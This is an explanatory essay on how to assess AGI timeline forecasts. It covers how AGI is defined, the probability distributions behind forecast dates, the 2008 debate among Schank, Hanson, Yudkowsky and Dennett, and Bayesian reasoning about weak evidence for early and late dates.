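# The evidence behind AGI timeline predictions and how to assess such forecasts

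## What a timeline forecast claims and what could support it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when AGI, or a defined stand-in for it, will arrive. It may be a single date or a set of probabilities for many dates. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and the forecasts now inform decisions by governments, companies and research funders.

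Published timeline forecasts differ by decades. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord used the two forecasts as examples of short and long timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Amodei and Erdil disagree about the pace of AI, but the gap between their dates is a poor measure of that disagreement because they are forecasting different events, and one gives a most likely date while the other gives a median.

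### The event behind the date

There is no single threshold for AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses a similar definition. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of abstract problem-solving, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. A system that could do most paid work at human level after enormous amounts of training, but was slow to learn anything new, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

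Surveys use other terms. Katja Grace and colleagues, who have polled thousands of AI researchers, ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also ask about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two sound similar, but Sarma and colleagues report median answers 69 years apart in the 2023 survey, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI for a much lower standard, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

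Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term in 2016, meant AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ord uses it more loosely, for the point at which AI could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Evidence for the last two would have to come from economic statistics, not from examining a model in a laboratory.

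Sarma and colleagues sort these targets into stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, firms and the public use it widely, and later still it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. The delays between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that delay may not be a good guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

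The choice of event also changes what people do with a forecast. In wargames RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### A date as shorthand for a distribution

After defining the event, a forecaster who is unsure of the year has to spread probability over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, publishes his full probability distribution for when there will be an AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". He is a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

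T is the year in which that happens, and F(t) is the probability that T is no later than year t. The mode is the single most likely year. In Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it in March 2026, the mode is 2028. But F(2028) is only 27%, so he sees a 73% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of his most likely year. The median is the year at which F reaches 50%, and his is 2030. The 80% interval runs from the year at which F reaches 10% to the year at which it reaches 90%. His begins in 2027 and ends some time after 2050, with a 10% chance on either side.

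The mode falls before the median because the curve has a long right tail. On these figures, F takes about three years to rise from 10% to 50% and more than twenty to rise from 50% to 90%. AGI could therefore arrive decades after the median year, but only a few years before it.

Forethought's essay also divides the same distribution by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's numbers imply a 28% chance that the event falls in the term ending in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears this and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is too dismissive of the forecast but a better summary than "four years", which most listeners would take to mean between three and five.

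The year in the title of *AI 2027* stood for an illustrative early case, but many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Kokotajlo's median had once been 2027, though for a somewhat different event, AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. His estimate had moved later by the time he and his co-authors were writing. Ord expects critics to count 2027 as a failed prediction if the year passes uneventfully.

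Amodei's 2026 or 2027 and Erdil's 2045 now look less like two answers to one question. Amodei was naming the most likely years, something close to a mode, for AI that outstrips almost everyone at almost everything. Erdil was naming a median for the automation of remote jobs. With a distribution shaped like Kokotajlo's, the same person could give an early mode and a much later median without contradiction. (Amodei went further a month later, when he put a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly no later than 2030, and that claim really is incompatible with a spread as wide as Kokotajlo's.)

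A probability distribution shows how unsure the forecaster is, but it doesn't show that the percentages are well founded. Whether a 27% estimate should have been 7% or 57% depends on the evidence behind it.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. Forecasters try to ensure this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that determine whether the event counts as having occurred. Such criteria have proved hard to write for AGI, and in 2026 this became a practical problem.

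In February four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a commentary in *Nature* that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already count as AGI. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the piece, their standard requires breadth across domains and real depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a body. They reason that no human is perfect or masters everything, and that a person who can hardly move is no less intelligent. They rank the evidence in three tiers, from adequate conversation, to expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, to revolutionary discoveries of the sort few humans make. They hold that leading models have met the lower two tiers and that most people never meet the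 third.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of this case rests on benchmarks, standardised tests that measure particular abilities under controlled conditions. In his view, success on them does not entail general intelligence. Someone who does well in many hard examinations is usually competent outside them too. Chen and his colleagues make the same inference about machines, which is the step Marcus disputes.

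Industry figures set their own thresholds and dates for AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March that "we've achieved AGI". He was answering a question about an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, according to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’*. Huang added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*, also dated AGI's arrival to early 2026, but he meant models "as smart as a person".

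In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Huang announced that AGI had arrived, a claim he had first made six months earlier, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and adds that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

The strongest single piece of evidence for them was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard interface, which carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. At a different setting on the second interface, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined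 to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks. When it launched the test, before Astra's result, ARC Prize had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Later claims have not settled the matter. In November Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against a standard he stated in advance: as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. His verdict, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, was "almost", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The same month an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpoge, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, which he had worked out with Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, AI beyond human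 ability, had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports, that machines still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn in twenty hours. (Somebody answered that the 17-year-old had been training for 17 years.)

Press reports left the proof's status unclear. On 23 November, Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) reported that it was still unchecked. Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, but noted that humans still set the research agenda and supplied the opening strategies. Even a correct proof would show extraordinary depth in one field but be little evidence of the breadth that most definitions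 of AGI require.

Ord replies that a vague concept can still guide a plan. He pictures hikers looking up at a mountain whose peak is above the clouds. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they cannot say when they entered the cloud, but they were still right to rope themselves together for poor visibility and to pack cameras for the view from the top. He grants that the concept stops being useful near the boundary, and that for AGI it is already "a bit misty".

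This seems right, but the size of the disagreement matters. People who say AGI arrived in 2026 disagree by months about when, which hardly matters beside an 80% interval of more than twenty years. The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL medians matters a great deal. A definition can therefore be slightly vague, as long as it isn't swapped for a different one. Kokotajlo's forecast survives the dispute fairly well because he sets the bar at the performance of top experts on virtually all cognitive tasks, which is higher than Mollick's bar. If Mollick was right that Fable 5.2 fell short of the lower bar, then the event Kokotajlo forecast had not happened either.

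### Where a date can come from

A forecaster can base a date for AGI on four kinds of evidence. The first is personal judgement, where someone uses their knowledge of the field to name a year without stating a calculation. The second is the record of earlier predictions, which shows how often, and in which direction, such judgements have been wrong. The third is a base rate, or how often comparable events have happened, which gives a starting probability for each year or decade. The fourth is a measured trend, such as in computing power or the length of tasks that AI can complete, which gives a date once the forecaster decides what level would count as AGI.

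All four concern timing. Much of the support people offer for an early date instead concerns whether AGI is possible at all. For example, the human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, which is a strong reason to think that such systems can exist. But it was just as strong a reason in 1950, so it gives no grounds for expecting AGI in 2030 rather than 2090.

A little algebra keeps the two apart. Let p be the probability that AGI ever arrives, and G(t) the probability that it arrives by year t if it arrives at all. Then

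F(t) = p × G(t).

Suppose someone puts p, the probability that AGI ever arrives, at 80%, and G(2040), the probability that it arrives by 2040 if it ever does, at 50%. Her overall probability of AGI by 2040, F(2040), is then 40%. If an argument persuades her that AGI is certain to come eventually, p rises to 100% and F(2040) rises to 50%. It rises no further because the argument doesn't change G. To change G, she needs evidence about how much work remains and how fast it is going.

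Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard interface, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The gap is direct evidence of how fast AI is improving. It also makes it harder to argue that AI will never have the abilities the benchmark's games test. To predict a year for AGI from these scores, a forecaster would still have to say what score would count as AGI, and ARC Prize's position is that even 100% would not.

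## Schank, Dennett and the 2008 dispute over early and late dates

In 2008 a handful of AI researchers, bloggers and their readers argued over whether anyone had grounds for predicting either an early or a late date for AGI. They drew on the experience of people who had worked in AI, the evolution of the human brain and the falling price of computing. They had no large language models to test and no scores to extrapolate. Enough time has passed to check some of their claims.

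### Schank's change of mind

The argument began with *AI?* (2008), an essay by Roger Schank, a computer scientist who had been a professor at Stanford, Yale and Northwestern. He wrote it for the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about. In the 1970s and 1980s, Schank had told reporters that machines as smart as people would exist within his lifetime. AI "in the traditional sense", he now wrote, "will not happen in my lifetime nor in my grandson's lifetime".

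Schank admitted that his old forecast, "within my lifetime", had seemed safe because nobody could ever tell him he was wrong. He was in his thirties for much of that period, so it gave him forty or fifty years. His new forecast, that AGI won't arrive in his grandson's lifetime, is riskier because AGI could arrive any day and refute it. Nobody can confirm it until the grandson has died, which on an ordinary lifespan would be in the 2080s or later.

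Only one of Schank's reasons is directly about time. He wrote that after decades of work the field was "barely closer" to smart machines. Slow progress is some evidence for a late date, because a project that has moved little in thirty years is less likely to finish in the next ten. But Schank had no measure of how far the field had come or had left to go, and he had already misjudged that distance once.

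Schank's main argument was that people don't know how they think. They spend twenty years or more learning to speak properly and make good decisions, mostly without noticing what they are learning, and they tend to work out the reasons for their behaviour afterwards. A programmer who asks experts for their rules will therefore get a poor account of what they do. Schank thought this explained why expert systems, programs that tried to capture specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, had failed. Adding rules made the programs slower, whereas human experts get faster as they learn more.

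This was a good objection to writing intelligence out by hand, but it affects the date only if a machine can't acquire a skill until somebody understands that skill. Later systems have shown that machines can. The philosopher Daniel Dennett shared Schank's doubts about an early date, but he observed in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015) that the recent breakthroughs had come largely from turning away from human thought processes and using supercomputers to find patterns in data. Large language models later learned grammar from text without anyone working out how people do it.

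The failure of expert systems is even weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy (2016), a research funder that reviewed the history of AI forecasts, found that the excitement of the early 1980s seems to have been more about narrow commercial programs than human-level machines. If few people expected expert systems to lead to human-level machines, the systems' failure was not much of a setback for that goal.

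Schank also thought the field had chosen the wrong targets. Early researchers worked on chess because it looked like intelligent behaviour, but most people are bad at chess and don't plan as methodically as chess players do. Progress on a task that appears to require intelligence may therefore not be progress toward AGI, and this applies to ARC Prize's games as much as to chess.

Schank set an unusual standard for AI. He wrote that a truly intelligent machine would have to dream because it needed to, and would need a personality that nobody had installed. A machine that did every job better and more cheaply than people but never dreamed would count as HLMI but might not be what Schank meant by AI in the traditional sense.

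Schank wanted "specialized intelligences" instead. One would cover every shipping accident, another every interesting sales story, and a third would give presidents the decisions earlier governments had made in similar cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in *A Premature Word on AI* (2008) that people who can build a shipping program may build a general one too, and that the general one would matter far more. Neither argument gives a date for AGI. Companies now sell single language models that can discuss all three of Schank's subjects, so his preference for special-purpose programs was a poor guide to what people would build.

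### Many small innovations or a few large ones

Yudkowsky was responding to a post by his co-blogger, the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and said he had left with a view close to Schank's, at least for routes to AI other than copying a human brain into a computer. He also tried to explain the reasoning of the field's "old-timers", among whom he counted the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google. By his account, they thought AI mostly needed many small innovations. People who had worked in the field could roughly estimate the wait because they had a sense of how many innovations were missing and how quickly they came.

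Unlike most of Schank's reasons, this is an argument about the date. If N innovations are missing and the field finds r of them a year, the wait is about

T = N / r.

Suppose 500 small innovations are missing and arrive at random, averaging ten a year. The expected wait is 50 years, and the 80% interval is only about 47 to 53 years because the delays between so many steps even out. Now suppose one large insight is missing and has a 2% chance of arriving in any year. The expected wait is still 50 years, but the 80% interval is about 5 to 115 years. A forecaster can therefore be confident of a late date if they believe AGI needs many small innovations, but can't be confident of any date if they are waiting for a breakthrough.

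That confidence depends on knowing N and r. If the old-timers had N wrong by a factor of two in either direction, an estimate of 50 years could become 25 or 100. Hanson accepted that Schank found it hard to say exactly what his sense of the rate was based on.

Yudkowsky thought major insights were still missing. He gave two examples of real progress, the mathematics of probability and Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect, but considered them far from sufficient. He also quoted a joke by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who had said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". The joke illustrates a difficulty for forecasters, because nobody knows how often such major insights will come, and Yudkowsky argued that a theoretical breakthrough can come without warning.

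Both men looked to human evolution for evidence. Natural selection never directly selected for the ability to invent guns or space shuttles, yet humans invented them, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that general intelligence has a few deep principles behind it. Hanson answered that human behaviour might require many small innovations plus a few big ones, and that AI researchers might already have all the big ones. Evolution may help settle which of them was right about the structure of intelligence, but it doesn't show how fast researchers will find what they lack.

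They also disagreed about how far to trust Schank. Hanson thought that his long experience and celebrated achievements deserved much more weight than Yudkowsky gave them. Yudkowsky replied that knowing about minds is different from knowing what will happen six decades later, and that he saw no sign of Schank having worked carefully at prediction. As he told it, Schank had made an exciting forecast while he was hopeful and a gloomier one once he was disappointed. (Yudkowsky was also suspicious of researchers much older than himself. Hanson guessed that he placed the best age for judgement near his own, and bet that in twenty years he would place it twenty years higher.)

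In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. Brooks changed the question to when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and answered that this was well over 100 years away.

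If AGI was two to four centuries away in 2017 and progress was steady, the field had covered between 2% and 5% of the remaining distance by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that some scholars were by then calling existing systems AGI, even if prematurely. The missing innovations were probably fewer than the old-timers thought, or they came faster. Hanson could still answer that the last steps will be slow.

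### The dates Yudkowsky had given

The reader who defended Schank in the comments wrote that there was very little evidence for Yudkowsky's "proposed timeframe". In his reply, Yudkowsky had said that people who know little about a problem should widen their range of dates in both directions, but he had not proposed any dates himself.

Yudkowsky had previously named dates for the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a calculation he published in 1996, which arrived at 2021 by extrapolating hardware progress and assuming that better hardware would speed up its own improvement. His *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set a target date of 2010, with 2005 preferable, but he stated explicitly that this was not a projection.

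A year later he was making projections. When a correspondent noted that his date had moved from 2035 to 2025 to 2008, Yudkowsky explained why in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001). He believed he had worked out how to build the necessary AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the required computing power by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, on the theory that the brain needs so many neurons working in parallel only because each is slow. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science somewhat faster.

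His remaining reason was that he had begun to ask when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. That question is sensible for planning, but the answer depends on the early end of the probability distribution, so a date chosen this way will usually be earlier than the forecaster's median.

In January 2002, Yudkowsky's *Re: When Singularity?* gave a range of 2005 to 2020 for the Singularity, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later said that he had started with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and widened it until an arrival outside the range no longer seemed very likely. Both ranges have now passed without a Singularity, as has 2025, which in 2001 he called "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

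Yudkowsky seems to have given up these dates by 2008. Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* (2007), a summary of a radio interview, reports that in September 2007 he was sceptical of claims that powerful AI would arrive between 2020 and 2030, because nobody understood the human mind well enough to build it. In the 2008 comments he described writing for successors who would first read him at 15 to 17 and then need ten years of training. He would hardly have planned that way if he still expected the Singularity by 2015, so the commenter was probably attacking a time frame he no longer held.

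His reason for scepticism in 2007 is close to Schank's reason for a late date, but the two men used it differently. Schank based a forecast that ruled out most of a century on a lack of understanding, and Yudkowsky objected that this treats ignorance as knowledge.

### Dennett on what people will choose to build

Dennett thought AGI was possible in principle but not close. In a video interview from about 2009, he said a Singularity in the near future was "just not plausible" and said he disagreed with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of an early date. His doubts then were about the software.

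By 2015 Dennett was comparing the Singularity to an urban legend. He offered no date, and he thought that arguing over whether it was ten, a hundred or a thousand years away distracted people from the nearer danger of handing control to machines that do not understand what they are doing. Doctors, for example, were coming to depend on diagnostic systems, and people were leaving map-reading to GPS. These worries are consistent with AGI arriving in 2030 or in 2300.

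Dennett gave a fuller argument in March 2019, in a public conversation in Brooklyn with the philosopher David Chalmers, transcribed in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). He described people as "robots made of robots made of robots", so he saw no obstacle in principle to a conscious machine. "But we're not going to see it," he said. He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build, but which he said nobody will build in a thousand years because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought the world already has plenty of conscious agents and that people should build smart tools, not artificial colleagues.

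This reason does bear on the date, since a machine that nobody wants to build may never be built. Chalmers doubted that people would refrain from building one. He noted that Tesla's navigation software had begun by showing drivers a route and now had a mode in which the car followed the route itself. He expected armies and financial traders to have much stronger incentives to let machines act without a human. Chalmers had the stronger case, at least on whether people would try, since OpenAI had already written AGI into its charter by then.

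Dennett was also talking about a conscious agent able to take moral responsibility for its decisions. Definitions of AGI based on work or test performance don't require consciousness or moral responsibility. Machines could therefore take over every paid job, and he could still be right that nobody would build such an agent.

Chalmers himself said that general human-level intelligence was not coming in the next twenty years but might come this century. Dennett replied that he agreed with almost everything Chalmers had said. But in the same conversation, Dennett asked who had known, twenty years earlier, that pattern-recognition tools like those of 2019 were possible. If those tools had surprised him, he had reason to be less sure about the next twenty years.

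### The argument from unlimited computing power

The comment that paired Dennett with Schank grew out of a question about Kurzweil. One reader wanted to know how the old-timers would answer his claim that exponential growth in computing power would make AGI feasible. Another, named Phil, responded with a thought experiment, and a third drew the conclusion about dates. Their argument has five steps:

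1. Suppose a computer had infinite memory and could finish any computation instantly. Nobody in 2008 would know how to build an AGI with it.
2. The obstacle is therefore software.
3. Trends in hardware therefore don't show when AGI will arrive.
4. Without those trends, there is very little evidence for an early time frame.
5. Schank and Dennett "could easily turn out to be right".

(The commenters left step 3 unstated, but the conclusion needs it.)

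Kurzweil's date for AGI is 2029. In an email that Marcus (2024) published, he said he had changed neither the date nor his definition of AGI, which is AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. His date for the Singularity is around 2045, and AI Impacts says his case for it rests largely on hardware extrapolation combined with a guess. He projects the falling price of computing to when machines match the brain's processing power, and expects researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain.

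Kurzweil's answer to step 2 was reverse engineering, since somebody who can copy a working brain does not have to invent the program. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that copying a system without understanding it is always the most difficult way to build one. He compared brain modelling to early flying machines that had feathers and a beak but didn't fly. He also recalled asking Kurzweil why he talked about brain modelling so much, and Kurzweil replying that it clearly showed AI to be possible. If so, brain modelling raises p, the probability that AGI ever arrives, but the timing depends only on the hardware trend.

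Phil's thought experiment was open to question even in 2008. He had rejected brute-force methods because a giant lookup table would need more data than anyone had, and because nobody knew how to describe the world formally enough for a theorem-proving program. But in the same thread, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, cited work by Marcus Hutter that extends a mathematical theory of prediction to agents acting in any computable environment. Hutter's ideal agent can't run on a real computer, but the computer in the thought experiment is hypothetical, so arguably somebody did know what to run on it.

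Later developments did more damage to step 3. That step treats hardware and software as separate problems, but cheap computing changes which programs work and how many experiments researchers can afford. Dennett gave supercomputers a central part in his account of the breakthroughs before 2015. Chalmers noted in 2019 that the AlphaZero family of programs had taught themselves to play Go from scratch and exceeded human ability. These programs learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, so they are of little use when computing is expensive. The growth of computing power was therefore evidence about timing, though nobody could have used it to predict a specific year.

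Yudkowsky later defended something close to step 3. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he treated the timing of AGI as the product of three factors. He argued that forecasters can try to extrapolate one but don't know the other two at all, and that ignorance of even one is enough to invalidate the prediction. This is right about forecasts that name a single year but too strong for those that give a probability distribution over years, because forecasters usually know a little about each factor.

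Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that computing gets roughly ten times cheaper every five years. Suppose a forecaster's highest estimate of how much computing AGI needs is a million times her lowest. A million is six factors of ten, so at Schmidhuber's rate her dates would span thirty years. That range is wide, but much narrower than "some time in the next few centuries". It also assumes that the software will be ready when the hardware is, which can't be established from the hardware trend.

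Even if one accepts the first four steps, the fifth shows only that a late date is possible, which is less than the commenter suggested. If there is no basis for predicting when the software will arrive, an early date is possible too, and Kurzweil could also be right.

### How the forecasts have fared

Schank died on 29 January 2023 at the age of 76, two months after ChatGPT's release, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away* (2023). Even Huang and Andreessen, who were quick to announce AGI, placed its arrival three years after his death. The forecast Schank gave reporters in the 1970s and 1980s was therefore wrong, but he was right in the first half of his later forecast, that AGI would not arrive "in my lifetime".

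Schank's prediction about his grandson is still unresolved, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2008. Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 76% chance of expert-level AI by January 2037, when a grandson alive in 2008 would most likely be under fifty. Even if expert-level AI arrives by then, Schank's defenders could deny that it is AI in the traditional sense, since he gave no resolution criteria and never said how to tell whether a machine dreamed because it needed to.

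Dennett died in April 2024, so he was right that he himself would not see a conscious machine. Chalmers' twenty years run until 2039.

Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 is also undecided. In 2017 Brooks still expected comparable machines to be more than a century away, and so did Hanson, unless people managed to emulate brains. Kokotajlo's median forecast, for an event at least as demanding, is only a year later than Kurzweil's date. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the year and for taking the growth of computing seriously. He will deserve less credit for his account of the software, because the systems that have made the date plausible learned from data and were not reverse-engineered from a brain.

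## What weak evidence implies about early and late dates

The commenter who defended Schank in 2008 argued that there was very little evidence for an early date, so a late one could easily be right. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how evidence should change a probability.

The prior is the probability someone holds before taking a piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines them:

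posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to AGI within 20 years, and then hears an expert confidently predict it. If experts are 1.2 times as likely to make that prediction when AGI is near as when it is far off, her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.3 and her probability rises to 23%. If they are 5 times as likely, her probability rises to 56%. If they would make the prediction just as often either way, she should stay at 20%.

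The same reasoning applies to confident late predictions. A ratio of 1.2 in favour of the late date lowers her 20% to 17%, and a ratio of 5 lowers it to 5%.

An uninformative early prediction is therefore no reason to move towards a late date. Weak evidence for Kurzweil's date, for example, was not evidence for Schank's. Someone who started at 60% should have stayed near 60%, and someone who started at 5% should have stayed near 5%. Weak evidence leaves people about as far apart as their priors were, so how they chose those priors matters a great deal.

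The ratio also depends on who is speaking. The head of a company that is raising money has reasons to predict AGI soon whether or not it is near, so the ratio for such a prediction is probably closer to 1.2 than to 5. Weak evidence can still add up. Ten independent predictions, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 61%. But predictions from ten people who have all looked at the same charts are not independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than one.

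### Narrow dates and long stretches of time

AGI is unlikely to arrive in 2031 or in almost any other single year, because a year is a short window whether it is early or late. The low probability of 2031 is therefore not a reason to expect AGI late, though people sometimes treat it as one.

In the earlier example, a single missing insight has a 2% chance of arriving in any year, so there is a 98% chance that it won't arrive next year. Next year is still the most likely single year, because the insight can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before then. The chance that it arrives in the fiftieth year, for example, is 0.7%.

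Comparing "in 2031" with "some time after 2031" is a mistake because the second covers every later year, so it would be more probable under almost any view of AI. Comparing equal spans is fairer. In the same example, the breakthrough has an 18% chance of coming in the first ten years and an 8% chance of coming in years 41 to 50. A forecaster who thinks several hard problems must be solved one after another would put the most likely period later, but that claim about the problems needs its own support.

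### Late dates need support too

The law professor Ryan Calo wrote that AI was "somewhere between a century and infinity away" from approximating all aspects of human cognition, and cited an "overwhelming scientific consensus". The economist David Friedman objected in a 2018 exchange on Cato Unbound. He agreed that human-level AI was unlikely within a decade or two, but thought nobody knew whether or when anyone could write the necessary program, so it might come "next week. Or next century. Or never." He pointed out that before DeepMind's AlphaGo, experts had generally thought a program that could beat a human champion at Go was at least five to ten years away.

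Simple arithmetic shows how strong a claim like Calo's is. A forecaster who assumes the same chance of AGI each year must put that chance at about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, to be 95% sure that AGI won't arrive between 2027 and 2100. Under the same assumption, a forecaster who is 95% sure that it will arrive by the end of 2030 needs a yearly chance of about 53%. Neither figure is a natural starting point for someone who knows little, so both forecasters need to justify theirs.

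Yudkowsky made the fullest case against confident late dates in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He recounts that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" often means only that the speaker can't see how to do the thing, and that people feel this way whether a technology is fifty years off or two.

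Yudkowsky is in effect claiming that an expert's "decades away" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. His two cases can't establish this, because he chose them knowing the experts had been wrong. The ratio requires two frequencies: how often experts say "decades" when a technology is far off, and how often they say it when it is near. If they say it 90% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, the ratio is 1.2, and a reader who started with a 20% probability that the technology is near should drop to 17%. The anecdotes make the second frequency look high, but nobody has measured either one.

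Yudkowsky also argued that to know AGI is decades away, a person would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, which is roughly the knowledge Hanson's old-timers claimed to have. At a conference he asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. Another predicted that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve. No one else answered. Systems scored 50 to 60% on the schemas at the time, and within months one paper reported up to 70%.

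The silence is suggestive, because somebody who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easier to say what will be impossible in two. But a researcher might be unable to name the next failure on a particular test and still have good reason to think that the whole problem is large. Similarly, an economist who can't predict next month's share prices may still know that a poor country won't be rich in two years.

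One reader of the essay compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. A forecaster who keeps saying "about 20 more" is making no error, but the forecast gives no warning. The comparison fits better if AGI needs a missing insight than if it needs many small improvements, since each improvement would shorten the remaining wait.

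### Three shortcuts

Many arguments about dates skip the likelihood ratio. A common one is that there is no evidence AGI is close, so it must be far off. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* includes a version of it. Its author thinks AGI needs deep scientific breakthroughs, sees no evidence that they are about to happen, and says they could easily take many decades. But something that could easily take decades might also take three years, so the last point can't support the flat prediction in the title. (The post has other arguments, including surveys of experts.)

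Missing evidence counts somewhat against a claim if people would expect to see it when the claim is true. In reply to Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who expected AGI later than he did argued that the absence of any sign of a powerful AI in a secret laboratory was weak evidence that none existed. Suppose clear signs would be visible 40% of the time if AGI were within 20 years and 10% of the time if it were not. Seeing none should then lower the probability of AGI within 20 years from 20% to 14%. The drop is small because the signs would usually be missing even if AGI were that close.

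Yudkowsky thought that other people's calm was especially poor evidence. He cited a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. He argued that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially safe, and that AGI will have no equivalent because every sign will be open to dispute.

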